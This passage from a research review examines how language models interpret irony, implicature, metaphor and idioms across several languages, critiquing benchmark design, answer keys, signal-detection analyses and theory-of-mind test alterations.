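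Results for the short exchanges were less orderly. Gemini chose the right implication in 86% of the English exchanges and 89% of the Chinese ones, while the average was 70% in both languages and guessing would give 50%. In English, Qwen3-4B scored 75%, well above the much larger DeepSeek (66%) and Llama-3.3-70B (65%). Having to answer immediately may have held some models back, since asking them to reason step by step helped more here than in the other two parts of the test. There is no human score for comparison.

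### Ten native speakers and two famous comedies

Gemini's lead over people rests on a small comparison. The native speakers were 20 participants from the University of Cambridge, and Cao and colleagues report their scores only descriptively, without statistical tests. On irony, Gemini led by two items out of twenty in English and one in Chinese. The participants were also told to go by their first impression and not return to earlier answers, so more careful readers might have scored higher. It is safer to conclude that Gemini performs at about the level of these readers than that it understands irony better than people do.

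The models may also have memorised dialogue from the shows, since transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are easy to find online. Cao and colleagues condensed the scenes and replaced the characters' names, but kept the wording of the dialogue. Memorisation would help most with humour, because the correct answer is the punchline from the script. Gemini's biggest leads over people were on humour, 12 points in English and 18.5 in Chinese. Memorisation would help less with irony, because those answers are new, although the script might still include another character's reaction to the remark. Asking the models to name the show or continue the scene would give some idea of how much they have memorised. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation for high scores, or the weaker models would probably have done better too.

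The answer key can also be wrong, or at least open to dispute. When native speakers choose the official punchline only two times in three, some of the other endings may be funny too. People can disagree even about ordinary scenes. For *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect speech, and three trained annotators chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. In one scenario, someone whose sibling keeps leaving them to cook says that it's fine and they can make dinner again. One annotator chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. All three agreed on only 14% of the scenarios.

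Seven language models matched the final labels about 25% of the time, while majority agreement among people was 54%. The human figure comes from the same annotators' votes that determined the labels, so it isn't an independent score. Choosing an emotion also differs from recognising irony. In one example, a programmer's mistake wipes out a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great". All three annotators chose sadness, so a model that answered "anger" would be marked wrong even if it had recognised the irony. Chun and colleagues therefore publish every annotator's answer, so that researchers can compare a model with the range of human readings.

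### Literal errors

On the constructed scenes in PILAPS, literal answers made up 79% of the models' errors in English and 66% in Chinese. For irony and indirect requests, the share was above 84% in both languages. Hu and colleagues found the same tendency in 2022, and it has persisted, at least in the models that still make many mistakes. Cao and colleagues suggest that models may choose literal answers partly because these share more words or meaning with the remark.

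Television dialogue produced a wider mix of errors, but literal answers were still more common among models than among people. For Chinese irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors, though the native speakers made only 20 errors on those items, three of them literal. In English, the gap was small, with 54% for models and 45% for people.

These percentages combine all eight models, and the weaker ones made most of the errors. Gemini and DeepSeek together account for only 77 of the 726 errors on English dialogue and 51 of the 751 on Chinese dialogue. Gemini made 18 errors in Chinese, and literal answers were not the most common type. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the best models are more literal-minded than people. Prompts that ask about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal errors, but in some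 cases the models chose a different wrong answer instead.

### English, Chinese and the origin of a model

Cao and colleagues found no significant overall difference between scores in English and Chinese after accounting for model and item type. The four models from Chinese companies averaged 67% across all tasks in English and 71% in Chinese, while the four from American companies averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese.

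The researchers suggest that the training data may be responsible. Only about 8% of the data for the Llama 3 models was multilingual, whereas DeepSeek has reported a heavy emphasis on Chinese. They also warn that they can't separate the effect of a model's origin from that of its family. Three of the four American models are Llamas, which lost between 11 and 15 points in Chinese, while the fourth, Gemini, lost less than one. The difference remained when the researchers left out any one model, but that still left at least two Llamas. The result may therefore reflect the Llama family more than American models in general.

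Performance on irony depended less on language than the overall scores suggest. On the constructed irony scenes, the eight models averaged 66% in both languages, and each group of models scored only three points higher in its home language. The television items don't isolate the effect of language, because they come from a different show in each language.

### Translating a test into Slovene

A test item can fail in translation because its joke or hint no longer works. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, adapted two English tests into Slovene and had to rewrite many items. In one joke, a French mime's death is announced and a doctor adds, "He went quietly." The Slovene word for "quietly" lacks the double meaning, so in the new version two clowns lose their jobs and leave "without a circus", a phrase that also means without a fuss.

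On 50 irony items, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96% with instructions in Slovene and 97% with instructions in English. Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 94%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 85%. The same Llama model scored 65% on the English irony scenes in PILAPS. Llama is unlikely to understand irony better in Slovene than in English, so the difference probably comes from the choice of items, and the two tests' percentages are hard to compare even though both tests go back to the same collection.

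The second Slovene test covers remarks that break Grice's maxims, along with some sincere ones. Brglez and Vintar recruited volunteers to take it, and each question received at least six answers. The volunteers answered 85% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-5 answered 81% or 82%, depending on the language of the instructions. The next table shows the scores by type of remark, with instructions in Slovene.

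| Type of remark | People (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks Quality, for example by irony or metaphor | 92 | 92 |
| Breaks Quantity | 81 | 66 |
| Breaks Relation | 89 | 85 |
| Breaks Manner | 67 | 67 |
| Sincere | 95 | 97 |

GPT-5 did as well as people at interpreting remarks that are plainly false, such as most irony. It did worse on remarks that give too little or too much information, as Grice's reference letter does. In one of these items, someone asks Ema how she enjoyed her holiday in a forest cabin, and she answers only, "It was so green." She means that she didn't like it. Nothing she says is false, so a reader has to think about what she would have said if she had enjoyed herself.

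People found breaches of Manner just as hard as GPT-5 did, which changes the meaning of an older result. *MultiPragEval* (2024), the source of the Slovene test, found that models generally scored lowest on Manner in English, German, Korean and Chinese. In German, Claude Opus scored 73% on Manner and at least 85% on the other three maxims. The items may just be obscure, although without human scores the result looks like a particular weakness of models. Some items had already lost clarity in translation from Korean into English, and the Slovene translators had to consult other language versions to work out what the speaker meant.

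Brglez and Vintar are cautious about the high scores because the models may have seen the original English items in training, and the Slovene versions are often close enough to the originals for a model to rely on what it learned from English. Good results on translated irony therefore can't establish that a model understands the irony Slovenes use with each other.

### Sarcasm and soft refusals in four Indian languages

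Items written from scratch in another language avoid these problems. For *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a Punjabi item, a person arrives late and an aunt remarks that the VIP has come and the programme can start. All five models interpreted this as a warm welcome. In a Hindi item, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"). Native speakers recognise this as a polite refusal, but models predicted that she meant to come.

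In multiple-choice questions where one of the three wrong answers was clearly the literal reading, the models chose it in 59% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In another task, the models judged whether a statement follows from a remark, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a teacher tells a pupil in Hindi that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam, and the statement might be that the pupil won a real fort. When the right answer was "contradicts", the models answered "follows" 54% of the time and "contradicts" 23% of the time.

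The models scored better on the multiple-choice questions, though larger models did not always score higher. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, averaged 86%, ahead of two models with more than 100 billion, one of them trained specially on Indian languages. But each combination of language and topic has only about ten questions, so the gap between Gemma's implicature scores in Punjabi (60%) and Malayalam (100%) is only about four questions. Singh and colleagues also had just one native-speaking author per language and report no scores from other speakers.

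Part of the difficulty came from the script. The main test is written entirely in Latin letters, which many Indians use when they type. When Singh and colleagues gave the models the multiple-choice questions in each language's own script, accuracy rose from 71% to 77%, though the effect varied a great deal between models and languages. They did not test any of the leading closed models, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 or Gemini-3.5-Flash would have detected the aunt's sarcasm.

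## Whether models use what the speaker knows and intends

A model might detect the irony in the father's "Oh, it is so pleasant here" just from the pleasant word next to a quarrel. Guo and colleagues provide the most direct test so far of whether models judge irony by what a speaker knows and wants, because some of their stories change only the speaker's situation.

### One remark in fourteen situations

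They took ten short stories from earlier psychological research, including the one about Amy and Cathy's opera, and wrote 14 versions of each. Five versions vary how well things went, from long applause to booing. Three keep the off-key performance and add a surface cue: quotation marks around "superb", a line break before the remark, or the word "however". The other six keep the off-key performance but change what the characters know, say or want. In one, Cathy has promised a superb performance beforehand, which gives Amy something to echo. Another states that both singers know they did badly. In two, Amy speaks to Bob, who missed the show, and in two she lies to the strict director.

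The study tested 300 Chinese-speaking adults and nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 took the test twice, with and without written reasoning, so there are ten sets of model results. All nine models are now at least a year old. The people and models answered five questions about each story they saw, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

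| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| Does the speaker believe things went well? | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Does she want the listener to think so? | 73.2 | 83.6 |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Does she expect the listener to think so? | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The models did better than people on the four questions about beliefs and intentions, but modestly worse on the question about irony, whose answer should follow from those four. Out of 140 stories, the models judged the irony correctly in about 96 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 100, while people's rate corresponds to 104.

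### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

A reader can do badly at a yes-or-no question by failing to tell the cases apart, or by telling them apart well enough but saying "yes" too easily. Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. It assumes that each story gives the reader an impression of irony, stronger on average for the ironic stories, and that the reader answers "ironic" whenever the impression passes a cutoff. The hit rate, H, is the share of ironic stories that the reader calls ironic. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the other stories that the reader calls ironic. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

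d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the groups, and it is negative for a reader who readily says "ironic".

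A reader with a d′ of 2.07 and a c of −1.5, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, would catch 99% of the ironic stories but wrongly call 68% of the others ironic. These rates come from z(H) = 2.07 ÷ 2 + 1.5, or about 2.54, and z(F) = −2.07 ÷ 2 + 1.5, or about 0.47. People had a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.41, which means 87% hits and 38% false alarms.

By this measure every model was more sensitive than people and also much more inclined to say "ironic". With the same sensitivity but people's criterion for saying "ironic", Gemini would have 93% hits and 27% false alarms, and would classify about 84% of the stories correctly, well ahead of people.

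The sensitivity figures (d′) are less reliable than they look. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each raised 40 false alarms on 60 stories. Judging by their published scores, Gemini caught all 80 ironic stories and Grok caught 79. That one story accounts for the whole difference between Gemini's d′ of 2.07 and Grok's 1.81, and the size of the difference depends on the rate researchers substitute for 100%, since z(100%) is infinite. On the questions about the listener's reaction and the speaker's expectation, two Gemini models have a d′ near 0, which would normally suggest guessing. But they raised no false alarms on these questions, and adjusting their zero false-alarm rates as in the other rows would give a d′ of about 2.5 or more.

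On the other four questions, Guo and colleagues report a positive c for nearly every model, which indicates a reluctance to say "yes", although they write that the models' readiness to say "yes" extends to these questions too. The reluctance and the readiness may both come from a tendency to doubt that the remark is sincere, since these four questions ask whether somebody thinks, or is meant to think, that things went well.

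### Mild disappointments

Across the five versions that vary the outcome, people's average irony rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose steadily from 0.09 after an excellent performance to 0.85 after a disastrous one. The models' average was already 0.38 when the show had gone smoothly to polite applause, and it was between 0.93 and 0.95 for every worse outcome.

At that next level, Amy has sung well, Cathy has gone off key in one solo, and the applause is brief. Amy then tells Cathy that they gave a superb performance. Amy may be mocking Cathy, comforting her or praising the evening as a whole. The models' near-certainty seems too strong for such an ambiguous remark. But the number of stories in each category implies that Guo and colleagues counted this version as ironic, so their scoring rewarded the confidence they criticise.

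The results for surface cues also don't fit well with the idea that models follow superficial signs. Quotation marks around "superb" raised people's irony ratings significantly more than the models'. The models' ratings had little room to rise, so this doesn't show that they ignore quotation marks, but it doesn't support the idea that they depend on them. The same ceiling complicates the test of echo. Cathy's earlier promise raised people's irony ratings and hardly changed the models', which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that models lack the mechanism described by the echoic theory. But the models already rated the remark at about 0.94 without the promise, so their ratings couldn't have risen much.

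### Lies that models call ironic

The versions with lies avoid this problem, because the irony rating should fall in them. When the story says that Amy wants to escape blame, people's rating of whether she wants the listener to think well of the show rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models' rose further, from 0.14 to 0.91. People also became much less likely to find the remark ironic. Their odds of saying so (the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no") fell to about a ninth of their earlier value, which would take a person from a 0.75 chance of "yes" to about 0.25. The models' odds fell only to a little under half, which took their chance of "yes" from about 0.94 to roughly 0.87.

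The models recognise that Amy is trying to deceive the director but still call her remark ironic, which Guo and colleagues call "intent-irony decoupling". They conclude that models detect a conflict between the words and the context and only simulate comprehension, without the second-order theory of mind that irony requires. Chen and colleagues describe a similar reaction to speech, in which neither the transcript nor the voice alone caused a false positive, but the two together did when they seemed to clash.

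One objection is that the models did better than people on the experiment's question about what the speaker expects the listener to think, which was designed to measure second-order theory of mind. Their ratings of Amy's intention also changed when her situation changed but her words did not, as one would hope from a reader who follows intentions. However, this is an easy case, because the line about not wanting blame nearly states the intention outright.

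Across all the stories in which the speaker wanted to be believed, the models recognised this about as often as people did, 68% of the time against 69%. They did better than people on this question overall because of the ironic stories, where they wrongly saw such a wish about 5% of the time and people 18%. Some of the wishes they missed were probably in stories like the one about Bob. If a model judges that Amy is joking and doesn't expect Bob to believe her, then calling her remark ironic is consistent with its judgement of what she intends.

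### What counted as the right answer

The researchers set the correct answers themselves, based on the design of the stories. They do not list the answer for each version, but only one sensible set of answers fits the totals.

| Versions | Stories | Ironic? | Does the speaker want to be believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things went well or fairly well | 20 | No | Yes |
| Things went less well or badly, and the listener knows | 80 | Yes | No |
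| The listener doesn't know, or the speaker is lying | 40 | No | Yes |

The last two columns are exact opposites, so the scoring counts a remark as ironic exactly when the speaker doesn't want to be believed. This follows from the usual definition of verbal irony and is reasonable. But the models' mistakes seem to come almost entirely from the last row. Every model raised at least 40 false alarms, and the average was 43, as would happen if the models called all 40 stories in that row ironic, along with about three of the ten in which things went fairly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then have made no mistakes on the other 100 stories.

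In that case, a shifted cutoff can explain the result only if the models rate real irony above lies. On average they do, at about 0.94 compared with 0.87 for the most explicit lie. The gap is narrow, and only the ratings for individual stories could show whether a stricter cutoff would separate the two groups. Guo and colleagues already have those ratings, so they could try every possible cutoff without running a new experiment.

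People did not agree with the answer key on these stories either. Their false-alarm rate was 38%, or about 23 of the 60 stories. Even if they called one in five of the sincere remarks ironic, they must also have found irony in almost half of the lies and the remarks to uninformed listeners. Some may have imagined Amy rolling her eyes at Bob. Others may have had situational irony in mind, as when a singer reports a triumph to her director after the audience has laughed at her.

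The models' instructions left room for the same readings. The models had to give the probability that the remark "constitutes irony or sarcasm", but the instructions defined neither word. When a story showed "a discrepancy between the literal statement and the true attitude", the irony rating was supposed to be consistent with the ratings for belief and intention. A lie also involves such a discrepancy, and the instructions did not specify what consistency requires. If a speaker praises a show she thinks was terrible and wants to be believed, a model could reasonably give a high irony rating because of what she thinks or a low one because of what she intends.

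The models also had to give all five ratings in a single reply, so each rating could influence the others. People answered the five questions on one page, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither set of ratings shows how readers judge irony when they haven't just been asked about beliefs. Prompt wording can also affect scores a great deal. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, adding an account of Grice's theory to the prompt raised one small model's irony score from 47% to 70%. Guo and colleagues could learn more by defining irony in the prompt, or by asking whether Amy is joking, lying or mistaken.

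A test with different questions suggests that models can tell lies from sarcasm. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used Strange Stories, short tales in which someone says something untrue, and asked models whether the statement was true and then why the character said it. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini explained every lie and white lie correctly and nearly every sarcastic remark. In the one sarcasm story that some of them misread, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour yet. This error, missing irony, is the reverse of the one Guo and colleagues describe. The test had only a few stories of each kind, and the tales are well known, so the scores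 are weak evidence of a general skill, but they are some evidence against the claim that these models simply confuse lying with irony.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that when asked to rate irony in this format, models from 2025 gave high ratings to nearly any praise the speaker didn't believe, and it made little difference whether she wanted to be believed. This is a practical problem for anyone who uses such ratings, but it doesn't show that the models fail to represent her intention. Whether they merely simulate understanding depends on what "simulate" means.

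### Popcorn in a transparent bag

Guo and colleagues see their findings as part of a wider pattern in which models pass standard theory-of-mind tests but fail when someone changes a detail. Ullman gave the best-known examples in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He began with a test that GPT-3.5 had passed. In the story, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but can't see inside. When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

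Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked about Mark, GPT-3.5 gave the basket 99%.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

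Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested his idea on a larger set. In stories where someone moves an object, GPT-4 got 97.5% right in the original form but none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object lay on the containers instead of in them. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on these two changes, so the newer model was better at the familiar story but worse at the changed versions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training text may be partly responsible, because people seldom write stories in which a character believes what is plainly true.

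Some of these failures involve something other than reasoning about other minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, add that a model can be "wrong for the wrong reasons", since each alteration brings new demands such as reasoning about materials. A written story also makes every detail seem important, so a reader who learns that Sam reads the label on a transparent bag may wonder why the writer mentions the label at all. Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on altered items, though not as badly as models.

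### Reasoning models on the altered stories

Models that write out their reasoning handle most of Ullman's changes. De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new items based on his principles, so that models could not rely on having memorised the published ones. The reasoning models passed most of the items in which a character can't read, wrote the label or hears the truth from someone else. On the items that did not involve transparent containers or a change from "in" to "on", Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it.

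On those two remaining types, nearly every answer was wrong, just as GPT-4's had been in 2023. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is at school. Adu ought to see the flower when he comes back. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they can't picture the scene. Claude's comment fits Ullman's explanation at least as well, because Claude recognised the familiar plot and gave the familiar answer. However, there were only two items of each type and no human scores, and some people might also expect Adu to go straight to the chest.

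More reasoning does not always improve scores on theory-of-mind tests. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three such tests. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another, and had mixed results on HiToM, whose questions involve up to four levels of nested belief (such as what one character thinks another thinks about a third). On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. Scores rose when Gong and colleagues removed the answer options. They interpret this as a sign that reasoning models match options to the story instead of working out an answer.

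A technical limit may explain part of this decline. Where a model allowed it, Gong and colleagues capped each output at 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's errors on HiToM peaked at that length, so many of them could be answers that the cap cut off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. This fits the idea that the model had been running out of space, but it also fits the researchers' view that long reasoning leads models into error. Irony requires only second-order reasoning, so failures at the fourth order are weak evidence about whether models understand it.

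Many small models fail at the more basic task of tracking what a character knows. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open models on 192 versions of the moved-object story. In half of the versions, the first character sees the move. Only 14 of the models reliably changed their predictions depending on what that character had seen. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The leading systems may do much better, because the study compared the probabilities of two possible next words without letting the models reason, and the largest models in its main analysis had about 32 billion parameters.

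A model may answer a question about a false belief correctly without using components specialised for reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) searched two open models for the components that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same components responded when a photograph was out of date and when a copied list in a computer program no longer matched the original. Signals taken from the photograph stories could push the model towards the false-belief answer about as strongly as signals from the belief stories. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

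A general mismatch detector would respond to both irony and lies. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the models also use what a speaker wants the listener to believe.

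## Metaphor and idiom

To understand "The computer is a turtle", a listener has to work out which feature of turtles the speaker is applying to the computer. It is probably slowness, but turtles also suggest long life, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*. A model could therefore give a sensible reading and still miss the speaker's point. Idioms pose a different problem, because a listener who has learned that "kick the bucket" means to die must still recognise the rare occasion when someone really does kick a bucket.

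Metaphors and idioms usually don't depend on the speaker's attitude, so a listener can interpret most of them without asking whether the speaker is joking, lying or mistaken. Someone who calls a computer a turtle, for example, thinks it is slow and wants the listener to believe that. Exaggerated prices, such as saying a kettle cost 10,000 dollars, are closer to irony because they mainly convey a feeling.

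### From new comparison to stored meaning

In the oldest account, a metaphor is a shortened comparison, and the listener looks for what the two things share. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that many everyday metaphors come from established mappings between a concrete domain and an abstract one. People who think of life as a journey can say they are at a crossroads or have lost their way, and others will understand a new phrase built on the same mapping.

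According to the psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner, people understand a new metaphor by comparing the two things it links, but with repeated use the word gains a second meaning that they can recall from memory. "Devour", for example, now has a second meaning when its object is a book. A model can treat a conventional metaphor like any other word with two senses, so only new metaphors test whether it can apply features of one thing to another.

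It is hard to measure how new a metaphor is to a model. One candidate is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) found only moderate correlations between surprisal and people's judgments of novelty, and the effect of model size differed between metaphors from real texts and synthetic ones. An imperfect match is to be expected, because a rare word is improbable even when used literally.

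### Three tasks, and an item that needs no metaphor

In the first kind of test, a model marks the metaphorical words in a text but does not have to explain them. Human annotators typically mark a word if its meaning in the sentence differs from a more basic one, as with "devoured" in "She devoured the novel." *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) extends the task to full texts and compares giving the model retrieved reference material, writing better prompts, and fine-tuning.

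Other tests have the model choose or write a paraphrase. One item in Fig-QA, a set of metaphors written by online workers, describes clothing with "the smell of a crowded gym", and the model chooses whether the clothing smells pleasant or awful.

The third task is inference, in which the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. *FLUTE* (2022) uses this format for metaphors, similes, idioms and sarcasm, and adds written explanations of the answers.

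Some inference items contain a metaphor but don't test whether anyone understands it. In one, the premise is that a woman was Chanel's muse for seven years, and the conclusion is that she was Chanel's muse. To see that the conclusion follows, a reader only has to notice that the premise already contains all its words. It would still follow if "muse" were replaced in both sentences with an invented word such as "blick".

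Overlap between the two sentences can also help when the answer is no. Another item pairs "And they felt it rising, rising" with "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". The only difference is that the second sentence replaces "it" with "the carpet", which the first never mentions. The reader can therefore reject the second sentence without knowing what was rising or whether it rose literally.

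### Overlap and accuracy in five datasets

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested seven open models, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, on 4,315 sentence pairs from five datasets. In four of the datasets, people or models had made the pairs largely by changing a few words in a sentence. The fifth, Meta4XNLI, contains more natural text.

They then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language and repeated the test. Scores mostly fell among the larger models, although they should have risen if metaphors were the difficulty. The table shows the results for the best model, Qwen2.5-72B. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, so a low number means high overlap. For example, turning "blunder" into "splendor" takes four changes.

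| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphors (%) | Accuracy, literal rewrites (%) | Edit distance, metaphors | Edit distance, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27 | 36 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does, and that any apparent ability to understand metaphors comes from a combination of surface features, examples in the prompt and general linguistic knowledge. The two datasets with the most overlap have the highest scores, and the rewrites reduced both overlap and accuracy in every dataset.

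The evidence that sentence length affects scores is much weaker. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences, about seven words on average, and the lowest score. Meta4XNLI has by far the longest sentences and the least overlap, yet Qwen did better on it than on two of the others. An exception this large matters a lot when there are only five averages to compare.

The rewrites also changed more than the overlap. Command R+ turned Chanel's muse into a woman who worked as a model. Working as a model does not make someone a muse, so Qwen correctly answered that the second sentence no longer followed, but it was marked wrong because the answer key had not been updated. In the other item, Command R+ wrote that people felt "something increasing in height", which makes a rising carpet more plausible than the original did. Some rewrites still contained metaphors. Qwen got 375 pairs right in the original and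 wrong after rewriting. Without knowing how many of these rewrites were faulty, it is hard to say how much of the fall comes from overlap.

The study therefore gives good reason not to take high scores on such datasets as evidence that models understand metaphor, but it is weaker evidence that they don't. The models also had little chance to reason, since even the prompt that set out the steps of the task allowed only five tokens for the answer.

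Current models do very well on items that don't depend on overlap in this way. Cao and colleagues used 20 metaphor scenes in each language, with five possible answers per scene. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 98% in English and 90% in Chinese, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 45% and 33%. However, the English scenes are several years old and use familiar kinds of metaphor.

### Metaphors from Serbian poems

In the best-known attempt to rule out memory, *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023), Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak first gave GPT-4 the questions from Fig-QA. GPT-4 chose the right paraphrase 91% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3 and 94% for people. It rejected both options in about 3% of cases, which counted as errors. On the questions it answered, it was as accurate as people.

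Since people found those metaphors easy, the researchers turned to 55 from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems, translated into English, such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". GPT-4 and 39 American students each wrote short interpretations, and three raters who didn't know that a model was involved scored them from 0 to 2. GPT-4's average was higher than any student's. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the psychology students, who were writing for course credit, may not have tried very hard, but GPT-4 could clearly produce apt readings.

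Some of the metaphors may have been in GPT-4's training text, since a web search found 19 of the 55 English phrases in texts published before 2022. Both GPT-4 and the students scored higher on these 19, but GPT-4's advantage was no greater than on the other phrases. According to its own output, GPT-4 could analyse 14 of the original poems, but when the researchers removed the lines with the metaphors, it could not supply them. These checks can't rule out every source in the training text, but they make it unlikely that GPT-4 was mostly repeating explanations from that text.

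The researchers also reversed the metaphors. People often interpret "A butterfly is a man" as a remark about men, presumably because they assume the speaker meant something sensible. The students interpreted the reversed metaphors in their original direction in 50% of their answers and GPT-4 in 56%, largely for the same ones (the correlation was 0.79). GPT-4 would be unlikely to match people this closely if it only listed things it associated with each word.

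Results were similar for whole poems. GPT-4 interpreted eight poems that were unpublished or too recent to be in its training data, and a poet acting as critic graded seven interpretations "excellent" and one "good". Three of the poems were his own, so he knew what he had meant by them. He found the interpretations accurate but flat, and eventually suspected that an AI program had written them.

Ye and colleagues found contrary evidence in seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model for twenty substitutes for a word, once with its sentence and once without, and found that the two lists tended to share words or contain close equivalents. They think these fixed associations help models with conventional metaphors but could mislead them about new ones. Earlier work found that the word "arm" can bias an interpretation towards war even when the context is unrelated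 to war.

The measure is generous, though, because a single shared word among the twenty earns the maximum score. A person who listed twenty substitutes for "appealed" would probably write "petitioned" both times, and in the example Ye and colleagues give, about a council that appealed, "petitioned" is also the right answer. Most of the test uses words like this one, whose metaphorical sense is hardly new. The test shows that models have stable associations, but not that these override the context when a metaphor is new.

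Ye and colleagues also scrambled sentences and found that this affected whether models detected a metaphor. They took this as a sign that models respond to irregular syntax. But word order helps determine who did what to what, so giving the same answer for "council case appealed stated by The" would hardly show better understanding.

### The same idiom in two meanings

Unlike understanding a metaphor, understanding an idiom is mostly a matter of remembering what the phrase means. But memory alone can't determine whether a speaker is using the phrase idiomatically or literally. In older tests, the grammar often revealed the answer. For example, "The bucket was kicked by him" can only be literal, because "kick the bucket" loses its idiomatic meaning in the passive.

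In *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) tested whether models can tell if an expression is literal or figurative when its wording stays the same. For example, a carpenter who sands against the grain damages the wood, while a woman who gives in out of duty may feel that it goes against the grain. The test has 2,066 sentences, half literal and half figurative, covering 402 such expressions. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it classified every sentence correctly for only 49% of the expressions. Mi and colleagues concluded that models often fail to use context.

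The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because each expression appears in about five sentences. A model that made mistakes at random in 16% of sentences would get all five right only about 42% of the time, and GPT-4o did slightly better than that. The weaker models' errors are more telling, because they tended to mistake literal uses for figurative ones. GPT-3.5 recognised all the figurative uses for 83% of the expressions but all the literal uses for only 44%. For Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 93% and 25%. GPT-4o had no such imbalance.

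The sentences may also contain a shortcut. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, which average 15 words, while the figurative ones come from existing collections and average 28. The models had little opportunity to learn this difference, because Mi and colleagues only prompted them.

### Rare, invented and forged idioms

A model might also work out the meaning of an idiom it hasn't memorised. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, collected 64,660 idioms in six languages and removed the last word from suitable ones, as in "every cloud has a silver". They counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply the missing word. The model then had to choose the right meaning from five options three times, with the options in a different order each time.

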